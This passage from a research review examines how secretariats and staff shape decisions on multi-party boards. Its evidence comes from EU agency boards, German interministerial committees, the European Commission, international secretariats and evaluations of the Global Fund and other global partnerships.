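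The Commission also had leverage through the budget and EU law. In budget discussions, it often asked members to fit the agency's activities to its budget and reminded them that any increase was up to the Council of national ministers and the Parliament. It sometimes hinted at future cuts. When it disliked a proposal, it could argue that the text broke EU law, which often delayed the decision. It also sent more people to board meetings than it had seats, with five attending at the drugs agency and between four and six at the environment agency.

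These accounts are more credible because many came from the Commission itself, where 20 of the 23 interviewees said that greater control over the agencies was a major objective. People may overstate their success, but they have little reason to invent an ambition that might embarrass them. However, Font did not set out to interview senior agency staff, so the directors' view of these alliances is largely missing. A national member would find it hard to tell a director who had persuaded the Commission to support the agency's own plan from one who was following the Commission's orders.

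It is also unclear whether the member states would have chosen differently with more information. Font found that many national representatives accepted the Commission's lead because it saved them from studying complicated files and bargaining with 26 other countries. A government that cares little about an agency may reasonably let others make the agency's decisions, so the Commission's influence on those boards does not necessarily mean that it dominated them.

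To test whether governments resisted more where they cared more, Font measured each agency's prominence by counting questions in the Parliament and mentions in 24 newspapers. Informal rules that favoured the Commission appeared at 11 of the 17 less prominent agencies, while members had outvoted the Commission at three of the five prominent ones. Her explanation therefore fits 14 of the 22 agencies. This is consistent with the aviation example, but the pattern is loose, and moving one or two agencies between the groups would weaken it noticeably.

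Votes are an awkward measure of the Commission's influence. Interviewees reported more than occasional voting on eight boards, and on six they recalled votes that left the Commission isolated. But when the Commission expected to lose, it sometimes changed its position or kept quiet. If a board never votes, then, the Commission may dominate it or may be giving way in advance. Font's interviewees could sometimes tell her which, an advantage over minutes, which rarely recorded how members had voted.

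The voting method may also matter. When votes were by show of hands, many members waited to see what the Commission or an important country did and then followed. One interviewee thought secret ballots gave more room to national interests and so made consensus less likely.

### What members read

The survey in Malan and Dimauro's study is ten years more recent than Font's and covered members' views of their own position. It received 268 responses in the first half of 2021, a response rate of about 25 per cent. Asked whether they could influence key decisions, 41 per cent said yes, 54 per cent said to some extent, and 5 per cent said no. In a separate question, 92 per cent felt able to take a full part in meetings and make their views known.

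Although 92 per cent of respondents feel heard, only 41 per cent are sure that being heard makes a difference. More than half chose "to some extent", which could cover anything from changing a sentence to blocking a budget.

People who answer such surveys are probably more involved than those who don't. In Malan and Dimauro's survey, 21 per cent of respondents said they belonged to an executive committee or similar body. Only eleven agencies had one. If each had about six members, that would be 66 people, or about 6 per cent of the roughly 1,070 people the survey could have reached. Some respondents may have counted other groups, but active members still appear to be heavily over-represented.

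Non-response could therefore greatly affect the result. The 41 per cent of respondents who said yes make up about 10 per cent of everyone eligible. The true share could range from 10 per cent, if no non-respondents would have said yes, to about 85 per cent, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but the response rate is too low to establish whether a majority of board members believe they have real influence.

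Almost all respondents (95 per cent) said they received enough information before meetings, but this figure is hard to interpret because many complained about the papers in their comments. Some found them too long to read in the time available. Others said documents arrived late, and one suggested they came the day before the meeting. One member wrote that delays made it impossible for the board to do its job properly. Some items came with no papers.

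These answers are compatible, because a member who receives 600 pages can have all the relevant information but too little of it in a usable form. Long papers are not necessarily a tactic. Agencies must satisfy financial rules and 27 governments, and a secretariat that left something out would soon receive complaints. But a busy member may miss the important page just as easily as if staff had meant to hide it. Several interviewees wanted shorter papers, and in some agencies a small group of members reads the documents first and gives the board a summary of the background, the agency's position and the options for a vote. This saves time, but the other members then depend on the group's choice of options as well as the staff's.

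Members know whether they had time to read a paper, but they can't know about an alternative that staff dropped before writing the paper. The 95 per cent would therefore include any members whom the secretariat had misled without their noticing.

Only a few comments deal directly with staff influence. One respondent saw a strong tendency to accept whatever the agency proposed, because it used "all its very competent staff to convince everyone" that its way was best. This comment describes persuasion, and the staff may well have been right. Other respondents thought the board relied too much on the Commission. Most members did not see the secretariat as a problem. Seventy-four per cent said it had enough resources to support the board, and only 5 per cent wanted to change its role, the least popular of the reforms offered. Members could hold this view because secretariats serve them well,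 or because they notice the help but not the choices staff make in giving it.

### Who does the checking

In the free-riding models, most members with small, equal stakes leave scrutiny to others. The comments that Malan and Dimauro collected are broadly consistent with this. Members described boards on which a few countries and the Commission did most of the talking while the majority stayed silent. One wrote that only a small group decided matters because only a small group understood them. Ten years earlier, Font's interviewees had similarly told her that the largest and oldest member states usually led and that delegates from small, Baltic and eastern countries rarely spoke.

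Board size may make this worse. In the 2021 survey, 58 per cent of respondents thought that the size and composition of their board affected its performance to a large extent. One wrote that people speak less openly when there are more participants, and others called their board too big to work efficiently or to discuss the relevant topics. These are opinions. Checking whether members of large boards prepared less than members of small ones would test the models much better, but nobody can do that because respondents did not have to name their agency.

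Members may also stay silent for other reasons. Some struggle with the working language, and others lack the seniority to commit their ministry. Some meetings have so many presentations that no time is left for discussion. Font also reports that some representatives perform poorly because they have not prepared, and others because their government has not given them a clear mandate. A silent member may also have read everything and agreed with it. Free-riding plausibly explains some of the silence, but the surveys don't show how much.

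Members may also scrutinise board business outside the meetings. One interviewee in the 2021 study said that summaries from preparatory groups were useful but did not necessarily change anybody's vote, because national authorities had already decided their positions. If so, the scrutiny happens in ministries, and a survey about meetings would not capture it. Nearly half the respondents also had direct contact with agency staff outside the board, and three quarters took part in other meetings or conferences. They can ask questions there that they wouldn't raise in front of 30 colleagues.

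Some members decide their positions together. One respondent complained that so many states coordinated before the meeting that decisions often seemed to have been made already. This is a disadvantage for members outside the group, but it could help members control the secretariat, as in the seven-ministry example.

### Directors, and the people members answer to

A board's most direct control over an agency is its power over the director. For the conference paper *European Agencies and Their Boards: Too Much Board, Too Little Monitoring*, Busuioc (2011) interviewed directors and board representatives about how well boards used this power. She found recurring weaknesses that seriously reduced the boards' ability to hold directors to account. Busuioc (2012) published the research in the *Journal of European Public Policy*.

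The members in Malan and Dimauro's survey were more positive about themselves. On a scale from 1 to 4, 84 per cent gave their board a 3 or a 4 for supervising the director. Boards may have improved in the ten years between the two studies, during which the EU institutions agreed on common guidelines for them. But Busuioc also questioned directors, who know what their boards failed to ask, while the 2021 survey had board members rate their own boards. Of the members surveyed, 62 per cent opposed regular assessments of individual members' roles.

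Fifty-seven per cent of members gave their board the top mark for adopting the annual work programme, but only 35 per cent did so for scrutiny and control of the agency's management. Malan and Dimauro regard such differences as marginal, but members who were generally pleased with their board were clearly less sure about its scrutiny of management. To approve a programme, members respond to a paper that staff have written, whereas to scrutinise management they must find out things that staff may not have put in a paper. The secretariat's agenda control and better information should make scrutiny harder for members, so the lower marks for it are at least what one would expect if the secretariat had an advantage.

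The board may be involved late even in choosing the director. One respondent said that members had learned the names of only two of the dozens of applicants, and blamed the Commission's role in the selection. The board still had the formal right to appoint the director, but someone else had already made most of the decision.

The members' accountability is also uneven. Most are mandated members, who should represent a national position and report back, although the food safety authority had independent members at the time of Font's interviews. One respondent in the 2021 study wrote that nobody knew what member states did with the information from the agency. Another described organisations sending pensioners who no longer had any connection with the board's subject. Members appointed by the Parliament have no formal way of reporting to it. These are individual complaints, and 54 per cent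 of respondents thought that the nominating bodies largely chose people with the right expertise. But a representative whose ministry doesn't ask what the agency is doing has less reason to ask the director.

### When members do take control

Two episodes at EU agencies suggest what can happen when a board lacks control over an agency and when it exercises control. In October 2020, journalists reported that Frontex, the EU's border agency, had been involved in illegally turning back migrants at sea. The board set up a working group to examine the allegations, and the EU's anti-fraud office investigated separately. The director, Fabrice Leggeri, stayed in office until he resigned in April 2022.

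Ten years earlier, Font's interviewees had said that the Frontex board voted regularly and sometimes outvoted the Commission. If it still did, its readiness to vote was not enough to produce a quick decision about the director. The length of the delay alone isn't enough to determine why. Members may have lacked reliable information about the agency's operations, in which case the delay would be a sign of the secretariat's advantage. Or governments may have broadly supported what the agency was doing at the border and seen no reason to remove the director.

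In the other episode, the EBA's Board of Supervisors showed that it does not approve every proposal put to it. In 2019 it rejected a proposed finding that the Danish and Estonian authorities had broken EU law in their supervision of Danske Bank, whose Estonian branch had handled large amounts of suspicious money.

But the people voting were themselves national supervisors, and a finding against two colleagues would have set a precedent for judging the rest. They may have been protecting one another, and they may also have doubted that the legal case was strong enough, which supervisors are well placed to judge. The aviation agency's members also had both expertise and self-interest when they resisted inspections of their own authorities. A board that its secretariat doesn't dominate can still fail at its task if its members agree that they would rather not be overseen.

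## Case studies of interdepartmental committees and international secretariats

The ministries of one government often have to write a joint plan on a subject none of them controls alone, such as migration or climate change. They usually send officials to a committee, where each ministry can block text that affects its own work. These officials are mandated members and, like the national representatives on EU agency boards, often receive a paper someone else wrote. Researchers have interviewed them and compared their plans, which helps show how much control a person gains by writing the first draft.

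### Negative coordination

*Policy-Making in the German Federal Bureaucracy* (Mayntz and Scharpf, 1975) distinguishes two ways departments work together. In negative coordination, the department responsible for a subject writes a draft and the others check it only for harm to their own remits. In positive coordination, all the departments contribute from the start and negotiate a single text. Mayntz and Scharpf regarded these as the two ends of a scale.

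Suppose an environment ministry drafts a flood plan with three measures: the environment ministry will restore wetlands, the transport ministry will raise some railway lines, and the agriculture ministry will stop subsidising crops on flood plains. Transport objects to raising the lines and agriculture objects to the subsidy cut, so the plan that reaches the cabinet contains only the wetland restoration. A shared warning system might have done more good than any of the three, but nobody proposed it, because officials who check a draft for harm have no reason to look for measures it leaves out.

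The drafting ministry therefore has a lot of control over its own subject but very little over other ministries' subjects. In the agenda-setter model, members must accept or reject the whole proposal. Here they can remove the parts that hurt them, but they rarely change the draft's definition of the problem. Positive coordination should produce broader and more original plans, but it takes more staff time and causes more open conflict, so negative coordination may be a sensible choice for routine business.

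### Three federal working groups

Radtke, Hustedt and Klinnert (2016) examined three working groups of the German federal government in *Inter-Ministerial Working Groups as a Panacea for Coordination Problems?* They read the groups' documents and conducted 24 interviews in 2014 and 2015, mostly with ministry officials. They asked who wrote the agenda, who drafted the papers and what happened when members disagreed. They classed a group's coordination as fully positive if at least two ministries shared the lead and all the ministries negotiated together.

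The environment ministry led the group on adapting to climate change. It chaired the meetings, proposed the agenda, circulated the papers and wrote the drafts, and one interviewee called it a "quasi-secretariat". The drafts reflected its view of the subject, but every ministry had to agree to the final text. Members saw their main task as defending their own ministry's position. The plan that the cabinet approved in 2011 put a single ministry in charge of each project and included no joint projects, so running the group was apparently not enough for the environment ministry to get another ministry to share a project with it.

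The economics ministry had the same powers in the group on raw materials, and probably more allies. Two of its subordinate bodies were permanent members, and two business associations also took part. According to one interviewee, the other ministries did not intervene in the content of its drafts, because the group "wouldn't make progress working like that". The environment ministry cared more about recycling and the economics ministry about industrial jobs. Ministries settled such disputes in pairs when they thought it necessary.

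This group comes closest to a committee that accepts whatever the lead member writes, although the evidence for this is one interview. The other ministries may have given up influence over raw materials policy, or they may have accepted the strategy because they expected to run their own programmes as before. Radtke and colleagues did not trace how the final texts were developed, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

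They classed only the third group, on immigration, as positive. The interior ministry normally dominated this subject, and some officials thought it treated immigration too much as a security matter. The foreign ministry proposed a new group, and the two ministries agreed to lead it together. They formed a steering group with the development ministry to merge the results of five subgroups into one report. Four other ministries were ordinary members.

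The subgroups only began to meet in spring 2015, and by the time of the interviews members had mostly exchanged information. The three ministries had not yet reached the difficult stage of writing one text together, so although shared drafting among ministries with different interests looks like a good check on any one of them, it had not yet been tested here. The group was also the only one that top civil servants had set up at their own level, so seniority could explain the cooperative mood just as well as the shared lead.

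Members' purposes may matter as much as who drafts the text. Hustedt and Danken compared two German committees in *Institutional logics in inter-departmental coordination* (2017). In the committee that reached a joint result, a "policy logic" prevailed, meaning roughly that members treated the task as a problem to solve. A "political logic" dominated the other committee, whose members could not agree. If members see a text as a contest between parties, a neutral drafter may not be able to bring them to agreement. The two influences are hard to separate, though, because members who distrust the drafter may start to see the text as a contest.

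### Five states and one strategy written by the centre

*Coordination of Wicked Problems* (Danken, 2017) compares committees in five eastern German states that all wrote reports or strategies on demographic change but were led by different kinds of office. An ordinary ministry chaired the committee in Thuringia and Saxony-Anhalt. In Brandenburg, Mecklenburg-Vorpommern and Saxony, the chair came from the state chancellery, the office that supports the state's premier. Danken interviewed participants and checked whether the documents connected different policy areas, set specific goals, and explained how the government would carry them out and monitor them.

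Nearly all the interviewees thought a chancellery would coordinate better than a ministry. But coordination in Brandenburg and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern was mostly negative, as it was in the two states where a ministry had the chair.

Outside Saxony, the committees typically agreed on a table of contents, and each ministry then wrote the part about its own area. The other ministries rarely challenged these parts, and editing was often limited to matching the style. The resulting documents mostly listed projects that ministries had already planned. The committees usually left out controversial passages. In Brandenburg, the passages that ministries had asked to have removed from the second demography report filled a separate 114-page report.

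In Saxony, the chancellery discussed the content with the ministries in detail and then wrote the whole strategy itself. Among the five states, only Saxony had a strategy with explicit goals and a schedule for carrying them out. The strategy also contained indicators for judging the state's economic and social position in 2030. The ministries tried to remove the indicators, but the chancellery kept them.

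Danken sees Saxony as the closest to positive coordination, and its strategy was clearly the most ambitious of the five. But the members of that committee wrote the least, and the strategy included indicators they didn't want. The ministries understood these indicators well enough to oppose them, so the staff weren't hiding anything. Still, the case suggests that members don't necessarily control a well-coordinated plan. A board that wants its secretariat to produce something better than a list of members' existing projects may have to let it win some disagreements with its members.

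A chancellery needed more than the chair to prevail. Danken traces its strength to the premier's visible support, a reputation for neutrality and the skill of individual officials. Brandenburg's premier became less involved after his close advisers decided that the subject brought too little political benefit. Interviewees there also called one official's retirement a turning point. In Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, the chancellery saw itself as a neutral moderator and did not try to shape the content. A secretariat on a multi-party board has no premier to appeal to, so it would probably find it harder to keep a passage that most members want to remove.

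Many officials spend their whole career in one ministry, which expects them to defend its interests. Each ministry must sign the text before it goes to the cabinet, so a chair who leaves a dispute unresolved will face it again at that point. Members also have little reason to help with the drafting if somebody else gets the credit. In Saxony-Anhalt, one ministry supplied large parts of the plan, but only the lead ministry could claim it as an achievement, which reduced the motivation to take part.

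### Offices that brief the chair and filter the papers

National cabinets have permanent staff who do similar work every week. The UK Cabinet Office has more than 2,000 staff, according to Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Interministerial Coordination* (2022), a comparison of 41 countries. One of its secretariats coordinates policy advice to the prime minister and the cabinet, and another supervises the progress of the teams that draft bills. Cabinet Office staff also brief the chairs of cabinet committees and write the minutes, whose wording can matter a great deal. If ministers liked an idea but settled nothing, departments would respond quite differently to a minute recording that ministers agreed to prepare it than to one recording that they noted it.

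Officials' committees support the chairs of most cabinet committees in New Zealand. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), they make sure that important papers are on track and have enough time on the agenda, and that departments write papers to fill policy gaps. They keep minor matters off the agenda if ministers and departments can settle them directly. They also comment on drafts, and they can see a paper as soon as a department uploads it for its own minister's approval.

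This filter saves ministers a lot of time, but they can't easily check it. Somebody must decide that a matter is minor, and a minister from another department might have disagreed if they had heard about it. It would help to publish a list of what the filter removed, as the migration fund's secretariat must do for ineligible applications.

Sustainable Governance Indicators gives its highest marks to central offices that regularly and independently evaluate draft bills against the government's priorities, and its lowest to offices that only collect, register and circulate documents. That ranking makes sense for a government with one programme and a prime minister who answers for it. But equal partners on a board may not have agreed on common priorities, and a secretariat that evaluated their proposals would then have to apply its own. Some partners might therefore prefer a secretariat that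 only handles documents.

Ireland's National Economic and Social Council, which advises the prime minister, is closer to a multi-party board. Its members include employers, trade unions, farmers, voluntary and environmental organisations, and heads of government departments. According to the OECD's *Co-ordinating and enhancing policy development*, the head of the prime minister's department chairs the meetings, and at each one the council discusses reports that its secretariat has drafted. The council sets its own three-year work programme, with contributions from the prime minister's department. Members can therefore choose the subjects, but their control of the advice depends on how much they change the secretariat's drafts.

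### A lead department and a central secretariat together

In the European Commission, each commissioner has one vote in the College, the meeting of all the commissioners, and the commissioners' departments prepare the proposals. Hustedt and Seyfried (2016) surveyed Commission officials about climate policy and found negative coordination between departments, much as in national governments.

*The agenda set by the EU Commission* (Hartlapp, Metz and Rauh, 2010) draws on 127 interviews with officials who drafted, coordinated or approved proposals. The lead department writes the first version and decides which other policy departments to consult formally. These departments usually have about four weeks to respond, and the rules treat silence as agreement. The lead department can work their comments into the text or attach them as open points for the commissioners. Departments can also object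 outright, which forces further talks.

Few disputes reach the College of Commissioners, which negotiated only about 13 per cent of the Commission's proposals between 2004 and 2008. Hartlapp and colleagues argue that the procedure favours the lead department and the Secretariat-General, the Commission's central staff. Their evidence establishes that these two had the opportunity to steer proposals. Showing that they used it would require comparing what each department wanted at the start with what the Commission adopted.

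The low figure also has an innocent explanation. Officials like to settle matters themselves because they fear that politicians will weaken months of careful drafting. But some deliberately leave a point open when they expect their own commissioner to win. Commissioners may influence many proposals that they never discuss, because officials know what the commissioners would say.

The Secretariat-General can limit the lead department's advantage. It influences which department leads, and it can join the discussions or mediate when departments disagree. It gained more power after Jean-Claude Juncker became Commission president in 2014 and chose ten priority projects. It then screened new initiatives and, as a rule, chaired the groups in which departments prepared the priority ones. *Political steering in the European Commission* (Brooks and Burgin, 2020) uses 35 interviews to compare energy,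 which was a priority, with health, which was not.

Each department first insisted on its own interests in the Energy Union strategy of 2015, and the combined draft contained mutually exclusive recommendations. The Secretariat-General and the staff of the responsible vice-president turned it into a more coherent strategy. In later work, the Secretariat-General often urged the energy department to include other departments' concerns. One official thought this was particularly useful to departments with a smaller role in a proposal. The secretariat also had better information than before because it had recruited three people from the energy department and one from the climate department.

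In health, the Secretariat-General mostly held back new policy. EU health ministers called for a new alcohol strategy after the old one expired in 2012, but the Commission declined to publish one, and two interviewees blamed the Secretariat-General's restrictions. A campaigner claimed it "would block even a communication", meaning a policy paper with no legal force. Some proposals did get through. Officials persuaded the Secretariat-General to support one on assessing medical technologies, which they could link to Juncker's economic priorities. But Brooks and Burgin also describe a "policy-making chill", in which people no longer developed ideas they thought the centre would refuse.

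The same secretariat therefore gave weaker departments a voice on one subject and kept a department's ideas off the agenda on another. Hustedt and Seyfried (2018) also argue in *Inside the EU Commission* that the secretariat's perceived importance varies. They surveyed officials about climate policy and linked departments' views of the secretariat to the pattern of political authority, officials' roles, the importance of the policy field, and the alternatives available in it.

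The Secretariat-General may not have been acting on its own preferences in either case. It works under the president's authority, and health officials saw it as screening proposals by criteria that politicians had set. The EU also has weaker legal powers over health than over energy, so some proposals would have faced difficulty anyway. If a secretariat reports to a board's chair or host body, members who follow the secretariat may really be following the chair or host.

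### Secretariats that serve governments

International secretariats are a closer comparison with multi-party boards, because the governments they serve have no common superior. In *The Unseen Hand in Treaty Reform Negotiations*, Beach (2004) studied the secretariat of the Council, where EU governments meet, and its role in negotiations to change the EU's treaties. Every government could veto the result and had its own lawyers and diplomats, so this is a hard test of whether staff can influence the members they serve.

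Beach nevertheless found that the secretariat influenced the negotiations. It knew the treaties better than most delegations and had seen earlier negotiations. It also worked beside the presidency, the government whose turn it was to chair the talks, and could put wording into the presidency's drafts. Its influence was greatest on legally complicated questions that mattered less to national leaders, and it depended on the presidency's willingness to use its help. Leaders paid much closer attention to how many votes each country would have in the Council. They bargained over this themselves at the Nice summit in December 2000, so drafts by anyone else had little chance of shaping the result.

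Biermann and Siebenhüner (2009), in *Managers of Global Change*, brought together studies of nine international environmental bureaucracies. They looked for influence on what people know and believe about a problem, on negotiations between governments, and on countries' ability to carry out their agreements. The secretariats' influence varied a great deal, although many had similar formal tasks.

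The secretariat for the ozone treaties had a small staff, but governments trusted it as a neutral and expert broker. The climate secretariat was larger, and governments controlled it much more tightly. Limits on greenhouse gases would affect most of their economies, and they did not want staff to promote particular solutions. Biermann and Siebenhüner explain the differences between secretariats mainly by the type of problem and by the staff's expertise and leadership. Size and formal powers explained less. Similarly, Font found that an EU agency's formal independence was not linked to the political influence that board members reported.

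Eckhard and Ege (2016) reviewed the wider literature in *International Bureaucracies and Their Influence on Policy-Making* and concluded that international staff influence policy. Later work has focused more on how far such findings apply elsewhere. Ege, Bauer and Wagner (2020), in *Improving Generalizability in Transnational Bureaucratic Influence Research*, called for researchers to measure influence more comparably, because case studies that define it differently are difficult to combine.

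### Complexity, salience and divided members

Complexity generally gave the staff more influence. The Council's secretariat had the most influence where the law was difficult, and the Commission's gained influence over energy when it hired people who understood energy. One would expect this if members find proposals hard to check. But in negative coordination, each ministry is the expert on its own remit, so a central office can know more than any of them about the whole subject and still lose the argument over each part.

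The effect of political salience, or how much attention politicians pay to an issue, is less consistent across these cases. In the treaty and climate talks, governments gave staff less freedom to act when an issue mattered more to them. In the Commission, the Secretariat-General intervened more in energy because it was important to the president. The German chancelleries also did more when the subject served the premier's interests. High salience probably weakens a secretariat when members handle the issue themselves, and strengthens it when a powerful leader uses the staff to push the members. Most boards of equal partners don't have such a leader, so the treaty and climate talks are probably the better guide to them.

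Disagreement among members can also either increase or reduce a secretariat's influence. The Commission's energy departments disagreed so much that they needed somebody else to write a coherent text. In Thuringia, disagreement increased before an election, the ministries' political heads took a closer interest, and a draft demography report failed. Disagreement seems to create work for a secretariat if members still want a joint result, but a better draft is unlikely to persuade members who would rather have no agreement.

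### How a secretariat helps members agree

Members may not want to reveal to each other what they would accept. Suppose one ministry will pay up to 6 million euros towards a joint project that costs 10 million, and another will pay up to 5 million. If each opens by offering 3 million, they may conclude that the project is impossible. A secretariat that both trust can hear the two limits in confidence and propose a split of 5.5 and 4.5 million. The secretariat has then changed the outcome to the benefit of both ministries.

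In this example the secretariat also chose the split. It could have proposed 6 and 4, or 5 and 5, and both ministries would still have accepted. A broker can therefore make every member better off while favouring one of them. Members won't notice this if they only compare the deal with having no deal. They would have to compare it with the other possible deals, and the broker may be the only one who knows what those were.

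A secretariat also remembers what members agreed before, which proposals failed and why. This is valuable when representatives change often, as FAO's did on the migration committee. Committees can develop some memory of their own. Danken found that officials who met repeatedly came to trust each other more and called each other more readily, and in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern this led to joint projects between ministries. Members with such contacts can exchange information without going through the secretariat.

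The case for a strong secretariat also depends on who would write the papers otherwise. Few boards can draft a text with twelve or thirty authors, so if the secretariat doesn't write it, one member probably will. The economics ministry's drafts on raw materials apparently met little resistance from other ministries, and the Commission's energy department tended to neglect other departments' objections. A secretariat has interests too, but it may have less at stake in any particular paper than a member with a programme to defend. This argument is weaker when the secretariat runs the programme itself, or when its host body is also a member that wants the money.

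### How researchers choose their cases

Case studies can make secretariat influence look more common than it is. Researchers have good reasons to study secretariats that people already talk about, since there are more documents and interviewees remember what happened. But suppose secretariats changed the substance of 20 out of 200 decisions, and a researcher studies the 12 decisions with the most memorable stories. Perhaps 10 of the 12 will be decisions that a secretariat changed. The published cases would then show influence in 10 of 12 decisions, when the true rate was one in ten. A review of many such studies would repeat the error.

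Case studies are also biased in the other direction, because some influence leaves no record. The alcohol strategy left one because ministers had asked for it in public. A researcher would find no record of an idea that a health official never wrote down because the centre would have refused it, or of a sentence that a chair removed before the other members saw the draft. Case studies may therefore overstate how often secretariats win visible arguments and understate how often they prevent an argument from starting.

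A random sample would help but is hard to draw. Radtke and colleagues chose their three working groups as typical examples, but nobody knows what a typical one looks like because the German government keeps no register of such groups. Biermann and Siebenhüner's comparison is more informative than a single success story because it includes secretariats with little influence. Danken compared committees by who chaired them, not by whether the chair had got its way. Only one of his three chancelleries strongly influenced the result. That is less influence than the best-known cases would suggest, but German ministries are unusually independent, and a central office might achieve more where ministries are less so.

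## Evaluations of boards that run shared international programmes

Many international aid programmes commission an outside evaluation every few years, whether or not their boards have done anything notable, so evaluations avoid some of the selection bias in case studies. Evaluators can usually read internal papers and interview members and staff. But the body under review often hires the evaluators and decides what they may look at.

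Most of these programmes have a single purpose, such as vaccinating children or controlling malaria. Their boards include donor and recipient governments, UN agencies, the World Bank, foundations, charities and companies. Seats usually belong to constituencies, groups of similar bodies that choose someone to speak for them. On the board of the Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, the countries of West and Central Africa are one constituency and private foundations are another.

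### Eleven partnerships and their secretariats

*Governance of New Global Partnerships* (Bezanson and Isenman, 2012) reviewed independent evaluations of eleven programmes, selected from 28 because they had mixed boards and their evaluators had examined governance. Such boards typically had more than 20 members, and some had 40 or more. The evaluators generally thought the programmes contributed to development. But they repeatedly found boards that had no realistic strategy, had not matched staff and money to their goals, and could not tell whether the partnership achieved more than its members would have separately.

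The boards also confused governing with managing. Governing means setting a direction, deciding how much risk to take and checking how well the managers perform. A board that redesigns a grant form, for example, is doing the managers' work. The World Bank's evaluators had already found in 2011, after studying 17 programmes, that boards spent too much effort on micromanagement. Bezanson and Isenman partly blame the way members get their seats. A member who speaks for a constituency generally can't settle a strategic question without consulting it first, and the constituencies want different things. Boards therefore turn to operational details, which are easier.

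Micromanagement, the opposite of secretariat dominance, was not the only problem. The table sorts eight of the eleven cases by the secretariat's position. The evaluators did not use the table's labels.

| Partnership | What evaluators found | Position of the secretariat |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund | Board spent time on selected details and too little on strategy | Micromanaged |
| GAIN (nutrition) | Board left the secretariat too small for its tasks | Too weak |
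| Fast Track Initiative (education) | Board insisted on a lean staff, who then couldn't fix the programme's problems | Too weak |
| Cities Alliance (slums) | Fewer staff per activity than at the World Bank, and unclear oversight | Too weak, and tied to its host |
| Roll Back Malaria | Slow hiring and payments through the World Health Organization | Dependent on its host |
| GAVI (vaccines), before 2008 | Four boards, and too little scrutiny of senior managers | Weakly overseen |
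| Global Water Partnership | Members too divided to set a direction or oversee management | Weakly overseen |
| CGAP (financial services) | Small specialist committees gave sound guidance | No clear fault |

In the other three cases, the main problems were between the members. Ten UN agencies share the AIDS programme UNAIDS, and evaluators found that its joint budget and work plans did little more than repackage what each agency was already doing. In IHP+, an alliance for health aid, only half of the signatories took part in the 2010 round of reporting on their own promises. At CGIAR, a partnership for agricultural research, the charities and campaign groups announced in 2002 that they could no longer work within the arrangement.

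None of the eleven is a clear case of a secretariat dominating its board. GAVI and the Global Water Partnership come closest, because their managers could probably have pursued their own preferences without the board noticing. But the reviewers who found that GAVI's managers got too little scrutiny also found that they got too little support, and the water partnership had only about 18 staff. Bezanson and Isenman cite no decision that staff at either body pushed through against members' interests.

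Secretariat dominance may be rare, but it is also much harder to detect than understaffing, which shows up in a headcount and which staff readily mention in interviews. A secretariat can also be both weak and dominant. If three overworked people write all the papers, they may run the programme badly while members see only the options they present.

Evaluators' conclusions also depend on the standards they use. Bezanson and Isenman's list of a board's duties draws partly on guidelines from an association of company directors. Company directors are supposed to put the company first, but a person sent by health ministries to represent them on a board is supposed to put the ministries first. An evaluator using company standards would therefore fault a constituency board because its members put their constituencies first, which its founders regarded as its purpose.

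CGAP, which promotes financial services for poor people, did best in the evaluations. Its full council left strategy largely to a nine-member executive committee of mostly finance specialists, and evaluators judged this efficient and effective. The World Bank housed the secretariat and appointed its director, but members hardly objected. Bezanson and Isenman credit the specialists. But nearly all of CGAP's members were funders, so they may have got on well because they had fewer conflicting interests.

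### Four votes can block the Global Fund

The Global Fund's *Governance Review* (2017), by its Inspector General's office, describes a board of 28 members, 20 of whom can vote. Ten votes belong to "implementers": seven regions that receive grants, two groups of non-governmental organisations, and communities living with the diseases. The other ten belong to donors, including private foundations and companies. The chair, the head of the secretariat and the World Bank are among the eight members without a vote. The board meets about twice a year, and more than 200 delegates also attend.

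A decision needs two thirds of the donors' votes and two thirds of the implementers' votes. If everyone votes, that means seven of the ten members in each group, so four donors or four implementers can block a proposal that the other 16 members support. Staff must therefore satisfy at least seven members of each group, which is a stronger check on them than a simple majority.

Many people at the Global Fund saw the voting rule as a way to make sure both sides counted. But the fund's Inspector General warned, as in a 2014 review, that a minority could use the threat of a block to steer decisions towards its own interests. The two voting groups also reinforced a sense that there were "two Boards in one". In a survey of the board, 54 per cent of respondents doubted that members struck the right balance between their constituencies' interests and the fund's.

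Board members who can each block a proposal may still leave staff with a great deal of discretion, because staff have to keep running the programme even when the board can't agree on what to tell them. The Global Fund's board had never agreed how much risk the fund should take, for example when it gives grants in countries where money may go missing. The secretariat therefore had no clear instructions, and the fund's Inspector General concluded that the board could not hold managers to account for the risks they took.

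### How members buried themselves in paper

Members of the Global Fund's board worried that they could not see enough of the secretariat's work to oversee it, so they kept asking for more detail. According to the Fund's figures, the papers for a board meeting grew from 488 pages in April 2015 to 861 in November 2016, of which 608 were only for information. Board and committee meetings averaged nine agenda items a day, with 52 minutes for each. Members with few staff of their own found it hardest to keep up.

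The Inspector General attributed the board's paperwork overload to a lack of trust between the board, its committees and the secretariat. Each of the members' requests was reasonable, but together they produced more documents than a part-time board could analyse.

When the board considered risk, it gave more than half of its attention to recovering misspent money and much less to whether the programmes themselves might fail. A board can therefore micromanage one part of the secretariat's work and barely oversee another. Frequent changes of membership added to the problem. Only 38 per cent of the members and alternates who attended in April 2015 were still there in November 2016, so the staff presumably held much of the board's institutional memory.

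In November 2016 the board overturned two decisions, on performance targets and an online purchasing platform, that its committees had supported unanimously. These refusals are better evidence of independence than most, because disputes are usually settled in committee. But the board also overruled the people who had probably studied the papers most closely.

Board leaders at the Global Fund thought they were holding senior managers to account, while the managers often saw undue interference in their daily work. The Fund's Inspector General had no strong evidence for either view. Complaints about micromanagement often come from the people being supervised, who may be annoyed by questions about missing money as well as questions about trivial details. An evaluator therefore needs to know what the board members were asking about.

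The review drew on interviews, surveys, and transcripts of the last four board meetings. The Inspector General did not publish the number of interviews. The review was part of the office's own audit plan, and the board's leaders sponsored it. They asked the office to hold back the report until they had prepared a response. Aidspan, which reports on the Global Fund, gives the release date as 28 September 2018, 17 months after the office completed the review.

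### What changed by 2026

The board's response dealt mainly with procedure. Aidspan reported that the board introduced criteria for choosing agenda items and tested a new approach to its papers in November 2017. The board also created a non-voting seat for new public donors. It planned to develop a proposal on its size and composition between 2018 and 2020.

The Global Fund's *Governance Effectiveness* (2026) is a paper written for the board's July 2026 meeting to get members' opinions on how to improve governance, not a decision. It quotes a 2024 assessment that found governance "on an upward trajectory" and much stronger than five years earlier. The main worry had shifted from distrust to a shortage of money and time. Countries were due to receive smaller grants, and the secretariat and the constituencies had less to spend on their own work.

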